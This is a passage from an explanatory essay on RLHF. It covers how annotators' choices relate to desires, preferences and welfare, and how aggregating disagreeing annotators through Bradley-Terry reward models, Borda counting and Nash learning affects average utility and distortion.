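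Even if the cells do represent values, how fast they fire for a given value depends on the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that the firing rate rises linearly with value, and more steeply when the range is narrower. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for the largest offer. Four drops of juice would then produce eight spikes a second when the largest offer is ten drops, and 16 when it is five. The monkeys' preferences between juices stayed the same when the range changed, so some later stage must correct for the difference in firing. A researcher who read strength of desire directly from the firing rate would conclude that the monkey wanted the juice twice as much when the range was narrower.

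*Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* describes other cells, deeper in the brain, whose activity is more like a comparison. These cells respond to the values of both offers at once, in opposite directions. Their activity therefore signals roughly how much better one offer is than the other, as a graded preference would. But the brain could also produce this signal by subtracting one value from the other, just as Schulz defined graded preferences from utilities.

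The dispute remains open, but for simple choices between juices, the findings favour the view that there is some signal for each option on its own and that the comparison is built on these signals. It's unclear how far this extends to annotators, because the monkeys in these experiments choose repeatedly between a few familiar juices, while an annotator usually sees two unfamiliar texts once.

### Asking the same annotator again

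We can learn something about annotators by asking them the same question twice, even if we don't know what happens in their brains. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases like this in two public datasets where people score items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers counted a person's scores for two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

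| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items with scores from the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |

The figure for PluriHarms overstates the problem. Only three of its seven pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was worse, and a careful annotator should have given it a higher score. For the three equivalent pairs, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In an extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

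In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical. One annotator scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, were non-attitudes and that 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. They classed four as artefacts of measurement, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

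We can't infer from these proportions how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that every greeting was classified as a non-attitude.

There is another possible explanation for the annotator's inconsistent scores in the greeting example. People in PRISM score several chatbots' replies to an opening message side by side, and the same reply might deserve 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three better ones. If so, she was reporting a comparison on a scale that appears to be for rating each reply on its own, and she could have ranked the replies consistently even though her scores varied.

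Inconsistency can also bias the combined results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. But someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

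An annotator's scores can drift without any change in which of two responses she thinks is better, so repeated comparisons are a more relevant test for RLHF. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. They marked one answer as slightly or much better, or both as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

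| First answer | Same side three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

We can estimate how noisy such choices are. If someone chooses one response with probability p each time, she makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% implies that p is 80%, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. For "much better", p is about 85%, and for "slightly better" it is about 71%. In the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities imply score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so "much better" would be worth about twice as much as "slightly better".

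This calculation assumes that all pairs with the same label are equally difficult. It also ignores the possibility that a participant answered "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to agree. With ten people and 75 comparisons, the difference between the two labels could easily be due to chance.

Still, the test gives some evidence on whether choices vary because annotators differ from each other or because each one wavers, which ordinary data don't settle. The same people wavered a good deal over answers to their own questions, even when they had called one answer much better. They may have remembered some of their earlier choices, which would make them seem steadier than they were.

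Repeating questions to check an annotator's consistency is expensive, so *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking whether the annotator's choices are transitive. Random clicks usually pass this check on a single set of three responses, so the annotator would have to judge many sets. Even then, annotators like Maurice, whose preferences are intransitive, would fail despite knowing exactly what they want.

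### Attitudes formed during the task

An annotator who gives different answers on different days may have had a real preference each time. She may already care about honesty within families before she reads the question about the elderly father. That standing attitude can explain her choice, and we could expect to find it again next month. Alternatively, she may construct her preference as she reads the answers.

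In one PRISM case, an annotator scored a chatbot's neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat preferring A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, but they object to treating a non-attitude the same way. Someone torn over whether a reply is balanced or evasive and someone with no view at all may both choose each response half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the responses equal scores in either case.

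How annotators read gives some clues about when they are forming a view. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who moved back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, while those who reread were more likely to agree. Moving back and forth may be a sign of indecision, or the two responses may just have been hard to compare.

People may also know less about their own choices than we expect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and, after some choices, to explain why the answer they picked was better. In 200 cases, four for each person, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants objected in only 9% of these cases. One participant, who had chosen an answer connecting Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised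 the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

In Wu's view, this challenges the assumption that annotators' preferences are stable. But the experiment tested whether people notice a swap, not whether they would make the same choice again. Someone can sincerely prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and forget a minute later exactly what it said. Some explanations also fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Others may have noticed but not wanted to complain.

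Earlier work that Wu cites provides stronger evidence that people construct their preferences. When people chose between two faces and then accepted the rejected face as their choice after a swap, this influenced their later choices. Their false belief about what they had chosen seems to have helped create a preference.

A constructed attitude may concern one option or compare two, and it may be strong or weak. Someone who first forms a view while reading the frank answer may want it very much at that moment. So evidence that people construct their attitudes doesn't settle whether those attitudes are desires or preferences. It does limit how far a developer can generalise from a score, because the attitude may depend on the wording, the alternative or the order in which the annotator noticed things.

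### Judging by a guideline

Annotators may also choose a label without expressing any desire of their own. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. Bansal and colleagues told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own subjective judgement, which combines two questions. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, annotators judged how well a reply was tailored to a particular person's concern about vaccines. They could do that without sharing the concern or wanting to receive the reply.

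An annotator who follows a guideline is like a judge at a diving competition, who can give one dive a 9 and another a 6 without wanting either diver to win. Her marks look just like graded desires because they apply to single dives and come in degrees. A reward model could recover her marks accurately, and we would still learn nothing from it about what she wants, except perhaps that she wants to do her job well.

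High agreement among annotators is not evidence that they share a desire. For the second round of the vaccine study, the researchers invited only the 8% of annotators who scored highest on tutorial examples. Agreement on comparisons rose from 57.3% to 73.2%, probably because these annotators understood the criterion better.

Repeating the question can't separate a standing attitude from a guideline either, since both should produce steady answers. Changing the instructions is more informative:

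| Source of the click | Same question, asked later | Same responses, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A standing attitude | Usually the same click | The attitude stays the same, even if the click changes |
| An attitude constructed on the spot | Possibly a different click | Possibly a different attitude |
| A judgement of fit with the guidelines | Usually the same click, if the guidelines are clear | A different click, if the other response now fits better |

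Real annotators are unlikely to separate these. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) asked annotators to mark specific errors in responses, some of which were paired with the wrong prompt. The annotators correctly marked the mismatched responses as irrelevant, but also tended to mark them as less factual, although irrelevance doesn't make a statement less true. Their overall impression apparently affected their judgement of a separate criterion. When they gave a single overall score, factual errors lowered it much less than a refusal to answer did.

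To find out what annotators want, a developer could ask some of them which of two responses fits the guidelines better and which they would rather receive. If the answers often differ, a reward model fitted to answers to the first question measures compliance with the guidelines, not the annotators' desires. That may be what the developer needs for a medical chatbot, since a patient's wish for reassurance is a poor guide to the correct dose.

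## Desire, preference and how well off a person is

Even if we knew exactly what someone wanted, we would still have to decide what that implies about how well her life is going. Many philosophers and economists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, but they mean different things by this. On the desire theory of welfare, getting each thing she wants makes her life better, and the more strongly she wants it, the more it benefits her. On the preference theory, her life goes better the higher it stands in her own ranking of how things might be.

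*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes two ways to judge how good a whole life is by what the person wants. We can add up the satisfied desires in that life and subtract the frustrated ones, or we can ask which life she most wants to lead. Either way, she benefits when what she wants happens, whether or not she feels fulfilled.

Philosophers often switch from desires to preferences to account for differences in the strength of desires. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe someone who badly wants a good job and would quite like a new bicycle. If we merely counted her satisfied desires, having only the job would be no better for her than having only the bicycle. The desire theory avoids this result by giving the job more weight. The preference theory avoids it without appealing to strength, because she ranks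 having only the job above having only the bicycle.

### When the two theories disagree

Derek Parfit imagined a case in which the theories give opposite answers. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once because he will give you an ample supply.

Suppose you satisfy desires with a total strength of 1,000 in a normal year. The drug adds 365 satisfied desires of strength 5, or 1,825, and frustrates your desire not to be an addict, which has a strength of 500. The total rises to 2,325, so on the desire theory you should accept the drug. Parfit thought that few people would accept. On the preference theory, those who would refuse are right to do so, because they rank the life without the drug higher.

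A desire theorist could count only the desires that a person wants to have. Heathwood objects that animals and people who never reflect on their desires would then get no benefit from satisfying them. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019), he distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction counts, the daily doses may add nothing to an addict's well-being, because she can feel driven to take a drug that doesn't appeal to her.

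The preference theory has trouble with people who have no view about their lives as a whole, and with people whose ranking of lives depends on which life they lead. Suppose a woman would prefer being a nun if she became a nun, and being a banker if she became a banker. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for the person. On this view, how good a life is for her depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about it from inside another life.

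### The zero point

A ranking of lives also doesn't show whether any of them is good. Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, considers utilitarians who want to maximise total desire satisfaction. They think adding a person is good if that person's overall desire satisfaction is positive and bad if it is negative, so they need to know where zero is.

Suppose someone's three possible lives have utilities of 6, 2 and −1. If we subtract 4 from each, they become 2, −2 and −5. This changes none of her choices, but the middle life has gone from good to bad. We can't work out from her preferences which set of numbers is right.

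Desires seem to provide a zero point, because a person can want something, be averse to it or be indifferent. For a whole life, zero could be the point at which satisfied and frustrated desires balance, but this depends on how we combine them into a measure of welfare. Imagine a woman whose desires have a total strength of 100, of which she satisfies 70. She then becomes depressed, and her only desire, with a strength of 5, is to stay in bed, which she does. If her welfare is the share of her desires that she satisfies, depression has raised it from 70% to 100%. If it is the satisfied total minus the frustrated total, it has fallen from 40 to 5, which is much more plausible.

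Van der Deijl and Brouwer argue that no version of the desire theory deals plausibly with people who gain or lose desires. Barrett (2022), in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, replies that a version based on totals can. That version gives the right answer about depression, but Parfit's addict is a problem for theories of this kind, because any new desire that is easy to satisfy raises the total.

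Preferences can supply a kind of zero point if they include attitudes to things that don't matter to the person. She may not care, for example, whether the number of pebbles on a certain beach is odd. If she would rather learn that she is having dinner with friends than that the number is odd, we can say that she wants the dinner. Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, points out that how far her preferences are satisfied has a different zero, at the bottom of her ranking. If she prefers having the dinner to the neutral news, she must rank not having it below the neutral news, so the neutral news can't be at the bottom unless she ranks everything equally.

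Neither zero shows whether her life is worth living. The bottom of her ranking is only the worst thing she has considered. Neutral news doesn't change what she expects, so a zero set there marks the life she already expects, whether that is years of pain or years of contentment.

### Comparing two people

Greaves and Lederman distinguish two kinds of comparison between people. A level comparison concerns who is better off. For example, the world as it is now is better for either of them than it was for the average slave in ancient Rome. A unit comparison concerns who gains or loses more. For example, Donald expects that if he gives $5 to a charity that provides mosquito nets, a child will gain far more than he loses. They think that any sane approach to large-scale public policy needs at least one of these kinds.

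Pruss shows how little we can learn about unit comparisons from preferences. Two people each prefer a brownie to ice cream, one strongly and the other slightly, and there is one serving of each. A utilitarian should give the brownie to the person with the stronger preference. But if these are the only two options, both people will rank every lottery the same way, by the chance of getting the brownie. We can set the brownie at 1 and the ice cream at 0 for both of them. Multiplying one person's numbers by 10 changes none of her preferences, but a utilitarian using those numbers would then give her the brownie.

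Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can't help here, even with more desserts, because it leaves each person's unit arbitrary.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that this problem defeats the preference theory. He takes utility only to represent preferences, so a person's utility is just her position in her own ranking. To compare Jill's position with Ira's, we might count the alternatives above and below each position, but there is no single correct way to divide up the alternatives, and there are infinitely many if we include lotteries. From rankings alone, we can tell only whether each person is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere between.

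If each person's ranking has a top and a bottom and we know the relative sizes of the gaps between options, Hausman thinks the only correct way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule, which puts the bottom of everyone's ranking at 0 and the top at 1. Others had defended the rule as a way of treating people fairly, but Hausman argues that two people at the bottom of their rankings both have none of their preferences satisfied, so neither can be better satisfied than the other.

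The rule has odd results. Suppose Ira and Jill live in identical flats and have the same preferences, except that Jill has also imagined living on a tropical island. Ira's flat is halfway between the worst and best things he has conceived of, so he scores 0.5. If the island is as far above Ira's best as Ira's best is above the worst, Jill scores only 0.25, so under the rule she is worse off than Ira just because she has imagined something better. Hausman accepts that the preference theory implies this and takes it as a reason to reject the theory.

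Weintraub (1996) replies to *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* in a paper of the same title. She thinks the original paper doesn't show that the zero-one rule is the only possible way to compare utility between people. She also questions its assumption that we must reject a theory of welfare if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people, because that assumption could be used against other plausible theories.

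### Preferring to be someone else

John Harsanyi suggested deriving comparisons between people from preferences alone, by including preferences about who to be. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each might also have "extended preferences" among four alternatives: being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat or fish, and being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating meat or fish. If someone prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish, that ranking contains a level comparison. If they also have preferences between lotteries over the four alternatives, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method puts Makena and Laurence on one scale, which allows unit comparisons too.

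It is hard to say what a preference for being one person rather than another is about, since Makena can't be identical to Laurence and knows it. Greaves and Lederman nevertheless think that people have such preferences. We readily say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. His inability to act on this preference doesn't show that he lacks it, because someone who is incurably ill can still prefer being well.

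Hausman objects that it is unclear whose extended preferences should count. Whether Ira is better off than Jill shouldn't depend on bystanders' preferences. Someone might prefer being Jill because her life is nobler, even if it is worse for her. And if someone prefers being Ira because he thinks Ira is better off, his preference depends on that comparison and can't be the basis for it.

Harsanyi believed that everyone ultimately had the same extended preferences, which would let him avoid choosing whose preferences count. Greaves and Lederman argue that even rational and fully informed people could have different extended preferences. We would then have to combine their rankings into one. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017), they show that this leads to a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings. They recommend rules that drop one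 of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the combined ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

Their main objection, which doesn't depend on that problem, is that a theory based on extended preferences must do one of three unattractive things. It may fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives. For example, if Makena's extended preferences determined everyone's welfare, and she ranked being Laurence and eating meat above being Laurence and eating fish, then meat would be better for Laurence even if Laurence preferred fish. The theory may instead leave a vast number of lives incomparable. Or it may make the connection between preference and welfare holistic, with no independent facts to ground it.

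### Whether desires solve the problem

Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that we should go back from preferences to desires. He agrees that comparing how far two people's preferences are satisfied raises a serious conceptual problem, and he finds the existing solutions unsatisfactory because none explains how to make the comparisons objectively. But he thinks the problem doesn't arise for desires. He claims we can already make a limited range of objective comparisons of desire satisfaction, and he is optimistic about extending that range.

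On Barrett's position, comparing the strength of two people's preferences is a problem of measurement rather than meaning. On Hausman's reading of the preference theory, each person's utility is only a position in a ranking, so there is no fact about whether "she prefers the brownie more than he does." If both people have desires with real strengths, the sentence can be true even if nobody knows how to check it.

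However, the strengths could belong to preferences rather than desires. If people have graded preferences whose strengths are real features of their minds, one person's preference for the brownie could be stronger than another's, and that would be enough to decide who should get it. But we couldn't tell from this whether the person who gets the ice cream is worse off than the person who gets the brownie.

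| What the two people have | Who would gain more from the brownie | Who is better off |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings, including rankings of lotteries | Not settled | Not settled |
| Graded preferences on a common scale | Settled | Not settled |
| Graded desires on a common scale with a zero | Settled | Settled |

The last two rows assume a common scale, which is hard to see how to establish. Pruss notes that the extra information in desires doesn't show up in choices, so it seems to require some felt intensity. He doubts that such intensities can be captured in numbers. Burdman argued that a desire may be strong in urgency, importance or motivational power, so we would also have to decide which of these to compare.

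A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?* proposes comparing people's desires by measuring them against one that people probably share. The contributor suggests that people who haven't drunk anything for 24 hours want water about equally strongly, because their nervous systems are alike. Suppose Alice wants a concert ticket twice as much as she would want water in that state, and Bob wants it four times as much. If their thirst is equal, Bob wants the ticket twice as much as Alice does. If Alice's thirst is only half as strong as Bob's, he wants the ticket four times as much as she does.

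Someone who believes in graded preferences could use the same method by assuming that Alice and Bob favour water over no water by equal amounts. Either way, the result depends on the assumption about thirst. Similar bodies and behaviour are some evidence for it, but they would be much weaker evidence that two people care equally about privacy or religion.

### Wanting more and benefiting more

Even with a common scale, the person with the stronger desire for something may not benefit more from getting it. Heathwood imagines badly wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists would count only what a person would want if fully informed. But someone may get no benefit from what his informed self would want. James Griffin, who hadn't acquired a taste for caviar, remarked that giving him some now would be no favour, even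 if he would want it once he had learned to like it.

A common response is to ask what your informed self would want for you as you are. But that self might despise your ignorance and wish you ill. If we stipulate that it wants only what is good for you, our explanation of what is good for you becomes circular.

Heathwood prefers to leave the desire for pie as it is. If eating the pie satisfies a desire of strength 5 and then frustrates desires with a total strength of 20, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go hiking, eating it is good for the person in itself but bad for him overall. A desire theorist who adds up the consequences this way doesn't need to know what anyone would want under ideal conditions.

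Desires about other people cause a different difficulty. In another of Parfit's cases, you meet a stranger with a supposedly fatal disease and strongly want her to recover. She does, but you never find out. Her recovery doesn't plausibly make your life better. We could avoid this problem by counting only desires about oneself, but then a devoted fan wouldn't benefit when her team wins. Requiring people to know that they got what they wanted would also exclude the stranger's case, but it would imply that a secret affair doesn't harm a spouse who never finds out.

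Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that desires differ both in what is wanted and in whose sake it is wanted for. A parent may want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own. On this proposal, two parents could want the award equally strongly but not benefit equally.

The preference theory needs similar restrictions. Someone who gives up her career to care for her father may rank that life first. If the preference theory counts all her preferences, it implies that she has sacrificed nothing. On the desire theory, she may get the outcome she most wanted and still have fewer satisfied desires over the next ten years than if she had kept her career.

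### What each theory would have to ask people

To apply the preference theory, we would need people to rank whole lives, or large parts of them, with good information and for their own sakes. We could ask about lotteries to find out how much better one life was than another. To compare people by the zero-one rule, we would also have to find out the best and worst things each person could conceive of.

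Under the desire theory, we could ask smaller questions, but we would need to ask more of them. We would have to ask whether a person wants something or is averse to it, how strongly, for whose sake, and whether it genuinely appeals to her. We would then have to find out whether she got it, and put her answers on the same scale as other people's.

An annotator's choice between two chatbot answers provides little evidence of how well off she is. The choice concerns a tiny part of her life, and because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, its scores can't show whether getting an answer is good or bad for her. A rating scale with a midpoint labelled "neither want nor don't want" would address the second problem more directly, provided that annotators use the midpoint in the same way.

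Annotators' payments don't provide a common scale either, because a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. Greaves and Lederman make this complaint about economists who tried to give policy advice without comparing people's welfare. These economists favoured a policy if the winners could in principle compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman say this amounts to assuming that an extra dollar benefits a rich person as much as a poor one. Developers could instead ask every annotator to compare each improvement with a shared experience, such as drinking water after a day without any, but they would then have to assume that the experience matters equally to every annotator.

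## Combining the comparisons of people who disagree

A developer who trains one chatbot for everyone has to combine people's comparisons, even if she has no way to compare how much they care. In the standard procedure, she does this by fitting a reward model. She records which response won but not who chose it, so she fits one set of scores as if a single person had made all the choices.

Suppose that 60% of people value response X at 0.6 and response Y at 0.5, while the other 40% value X at 0.1 and Y at 0.9. Assume for now that everyone's numbers are on the same scale. The average utility of X is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, and that of Y is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Y is therefore better on average, although most people slightly prefer X.

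Whether the reward model ranks Y first depends on how noisy people's choices are. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities, and everyone has the same beta.

| Beta | Majority choosing X | Minority choosing X | Everyone choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 40% | 47% |
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | almost 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 0% | 60% |

With a beta of 5, X wins about 38% of comparisons, so Y gets the higher score. With a beta of 50, X wins about 60% and gets the higher score. If the developer found annotators who made fewer mistakes, she could end up with a chatbot that people like less on average.

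This happens because a strong preference counts for more than a weak one only when choices are noisy. When beta is 5, someone in the minority chooses X 48 percentage points less often than she would by tossing a coin, while someone in the majority chooses it only 12 points more often. The minority has more influence on the result despite its size, since 0.4 × 48 is about 19 and 0.6 × 12 is about 7. When beta is 50, people in both groups almost always choose the option they prefer. Each person's choice then counts about equally, however much she cares, so the larger group wins.

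Developers can't fix this by making annotators careless, because the noise has to shrink as preferences get stronger, and accidental clicks don't become rarer as that happens.

### Borda counting

With more than two responses, a reward model can score one response above another that most people prefer, even when there is little noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

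*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores put responses in the same order as their average win rates. The scores reproduce each response's average win rate, as we saw with Nash learning. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so its average win rate must be higher too.

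Suppose annotators rank three answers to the question about the elderly father as follows:

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Frank | Gentle | Brief |
| 40% | Gentle | Brief | Frank |
| 5% | Brief | Gentle | Frank |

The frank answer beats the gentle answer 55% of the time and the brief answer 55% of the time. The gentle answer beats the frank one 45% of the time and the brief one 95% of the time, for an average of 70%. If all three are equally common in the data, the reward model gives the gentle answer the highest score, although a majority prefers the frank answer to either alternative. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda counting favours broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower majority support. Critics object that this rewards bland responses.

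As with the cycle of three answers, the scores depend on the mix of answers in the data. If brief answers make up less than a ninth of the data, the frank answer scores highest instead. A language model that writes many paraphrases of the same brief answer can therefore change which of the other two scores highest.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda counting with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. The frank answer wins two, the gentle answer one and the brief answer none.

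Borda counting also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 55% who favour the frank answer claimed to prefer the brief answer to the gentle one, the gentle answer's average would fall to 42.5% and the frank answer would get the highest score.

How much someone adds to the difference between two responses' Borda counts depends on how many responses she ranks between them, not on how strongly she prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company whose chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most customers slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

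Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method that always gives the same scores for the same data can rank responses by average utility in every population. Borda counting does rank them correctly if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. Random errors of judgement might meet this condition, but differences in income wouldn't. Catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't conclude that developers should always give such preferences full weight.

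They propose training the reward model to output a range of scores for each response, so that developers can see where people may disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the responses accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two halves. Developers can use the range to spot a conflict, but they can't always tell from it which response has the higher average utility, because it comes from the same comparisons.

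### How much average utility is lost

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the result can be, using a model in which each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same beta for everyone. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case over all populations. In the 60-40 example, a method that always chose X would have a ratio of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65, so its distortion would be at least 1.65.

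If each person makes only one comparison, some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose beta is 5 and one of many responses is special. About 20% of people value the special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. When people compare the special response with any other, the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so together they choose it exactly half the time. They also choose each response half the time when comparing any two of the others.

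In every comparison, the two responses are therefore equally likely to win, whichever response is special. The developer can only guess which one it is, and with many responses she will almost always guess wrong. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, so a wrong guess gets her about 40% of the highest possible average utility.

By making the majority's utilities smaller still, and adjusting the size of the minority to match, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

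F = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

F is about 2.5 when beta is 5, and close to beta/2 when beta is large. If someone has only a 1% chance of choosing a response she values at 0 over one she values at 1, beta is about 4.6 and F is 2.34.

With two or more comparisons per person, a method could in principle identify the minority by looking for people who keep choosing the same response. But the bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other by majority vote. Borda counting and Nash learning are both such methods.

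### Why Nash learning has a guarantee

Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly F, the best possible. The proof replaces the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear bound, because averages of linear expressions depend only on average utilities.

Suppose beta is 5, and someone values one response at u and another at v. Gölz and colleagues show that

P(first over second) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25u − 0.493v

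The slope of the curve where the utilities are equal is always beta/4, which here is 1.25. When the utilities differ by 1, the probability is 0.493 above one half.

If u is larger than v, the left side is at most 1.25(u − v), because the curve lies below the line with its steepest slope. This is no more than 1.25u − 0.493v, because v isn't negative. If v is larger, the left side is at most −0.493(v − u), because the curve flattens towards its limit, so a gap of less than 1 has a more than proportional effect. This is also no more than 1.25u − 0.493v, because u isn't negative.

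We can now let the first response come from the Nash model and the second from the model with the highest average utility. Averaged over everyone, the Nash model wins at least half the time against any alternative, so the average of the left side is at least zero. Therefore

0 ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of Nash model) − 0.493 × (best average utility)

The Nash model's average utility is then at least 0.493/1.25, or about 39%, of the best, so its distortion is at most 2.53. The argument holds no matter how close the models must stay to the starting model, provided the same limit applies to both.

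Despite this worst-case guarantee, Nash learning can miss the better response in a particular case. With a beta of 50, it would always choose X in the 60-40 example, just as RLHF would.

### When RLHF does worse

For large values of beta, Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF has a distortion of at least about beta, roughly twice the unavoidable amount, even if the developer doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting version. They also prove an upper bound of F², which is about 6.4 when beta is 5.

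RLHF can do much worse if the model has to stay close to its starting version. In an example with three responses and a beta of 10, nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other two at 0. C is in almost every comparison and almost always wins. Because of the few people who love B, it beats C 2.5 times in 10,000, while A beats C 2.2 times, so the reward model scores B above A.

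This mistake matters only if the developer can't train the language model to write C. Suppose the starting model almost never writes C, and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps it from writing C much more often. RLHF then makes the model write B almost all the time. B's average utility is 0.0002 and A's is 0.1, so people could have had about 500 times as much utility. With a beta of 5 and a suitably larger minority, they could have had only about 8 times as much. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with beta.

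They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developer doesn't choose the two responses in a pair independently. This makes them worry about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

A later paper, which shares an author with theirs, is more favourable to RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the starting model writes. In the example, C dominates the comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it. They prove that when there is no mismatch and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to beta, like that of Nash learning. A developer should therefore do better if annotators compare responses written by her starting model than if she uses someone else's dataset.

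### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A chatbot can treat different users differently. If the developer in the 60-40 example knew which group each user belonged to, she could give X to the majority and Y to the minority. The average utility would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is higher than any single policy could achieve.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups. If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning separately for each one, but a user who is both a parent and a coffee expert can only get one policy. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would divide the data too finely, since 20 groups can produce over a million combinations.

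Their algorithm keeps one policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for her groups. When she makes a comparison, the algorithm updates all of those policies. Brodkey and colleagues prove that with enough data, no fixed policy does much better than the algorithm for the members of any group. Each group's distortion is then at most about F, measured against the best single policy for that group. Small groups need more comparisons overall, because a smaller share of the comparisons comes from their members.

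The test of the algorithm used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The ratings were rescaled and treated as utilities. Training used one simulated comparison per person, and other people's ratings were used to measure the results. The six groups were everyone and five others defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

| Method | Mean distortion for the worst-off group |
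|---|---|
| Group algorithm | 1.08 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
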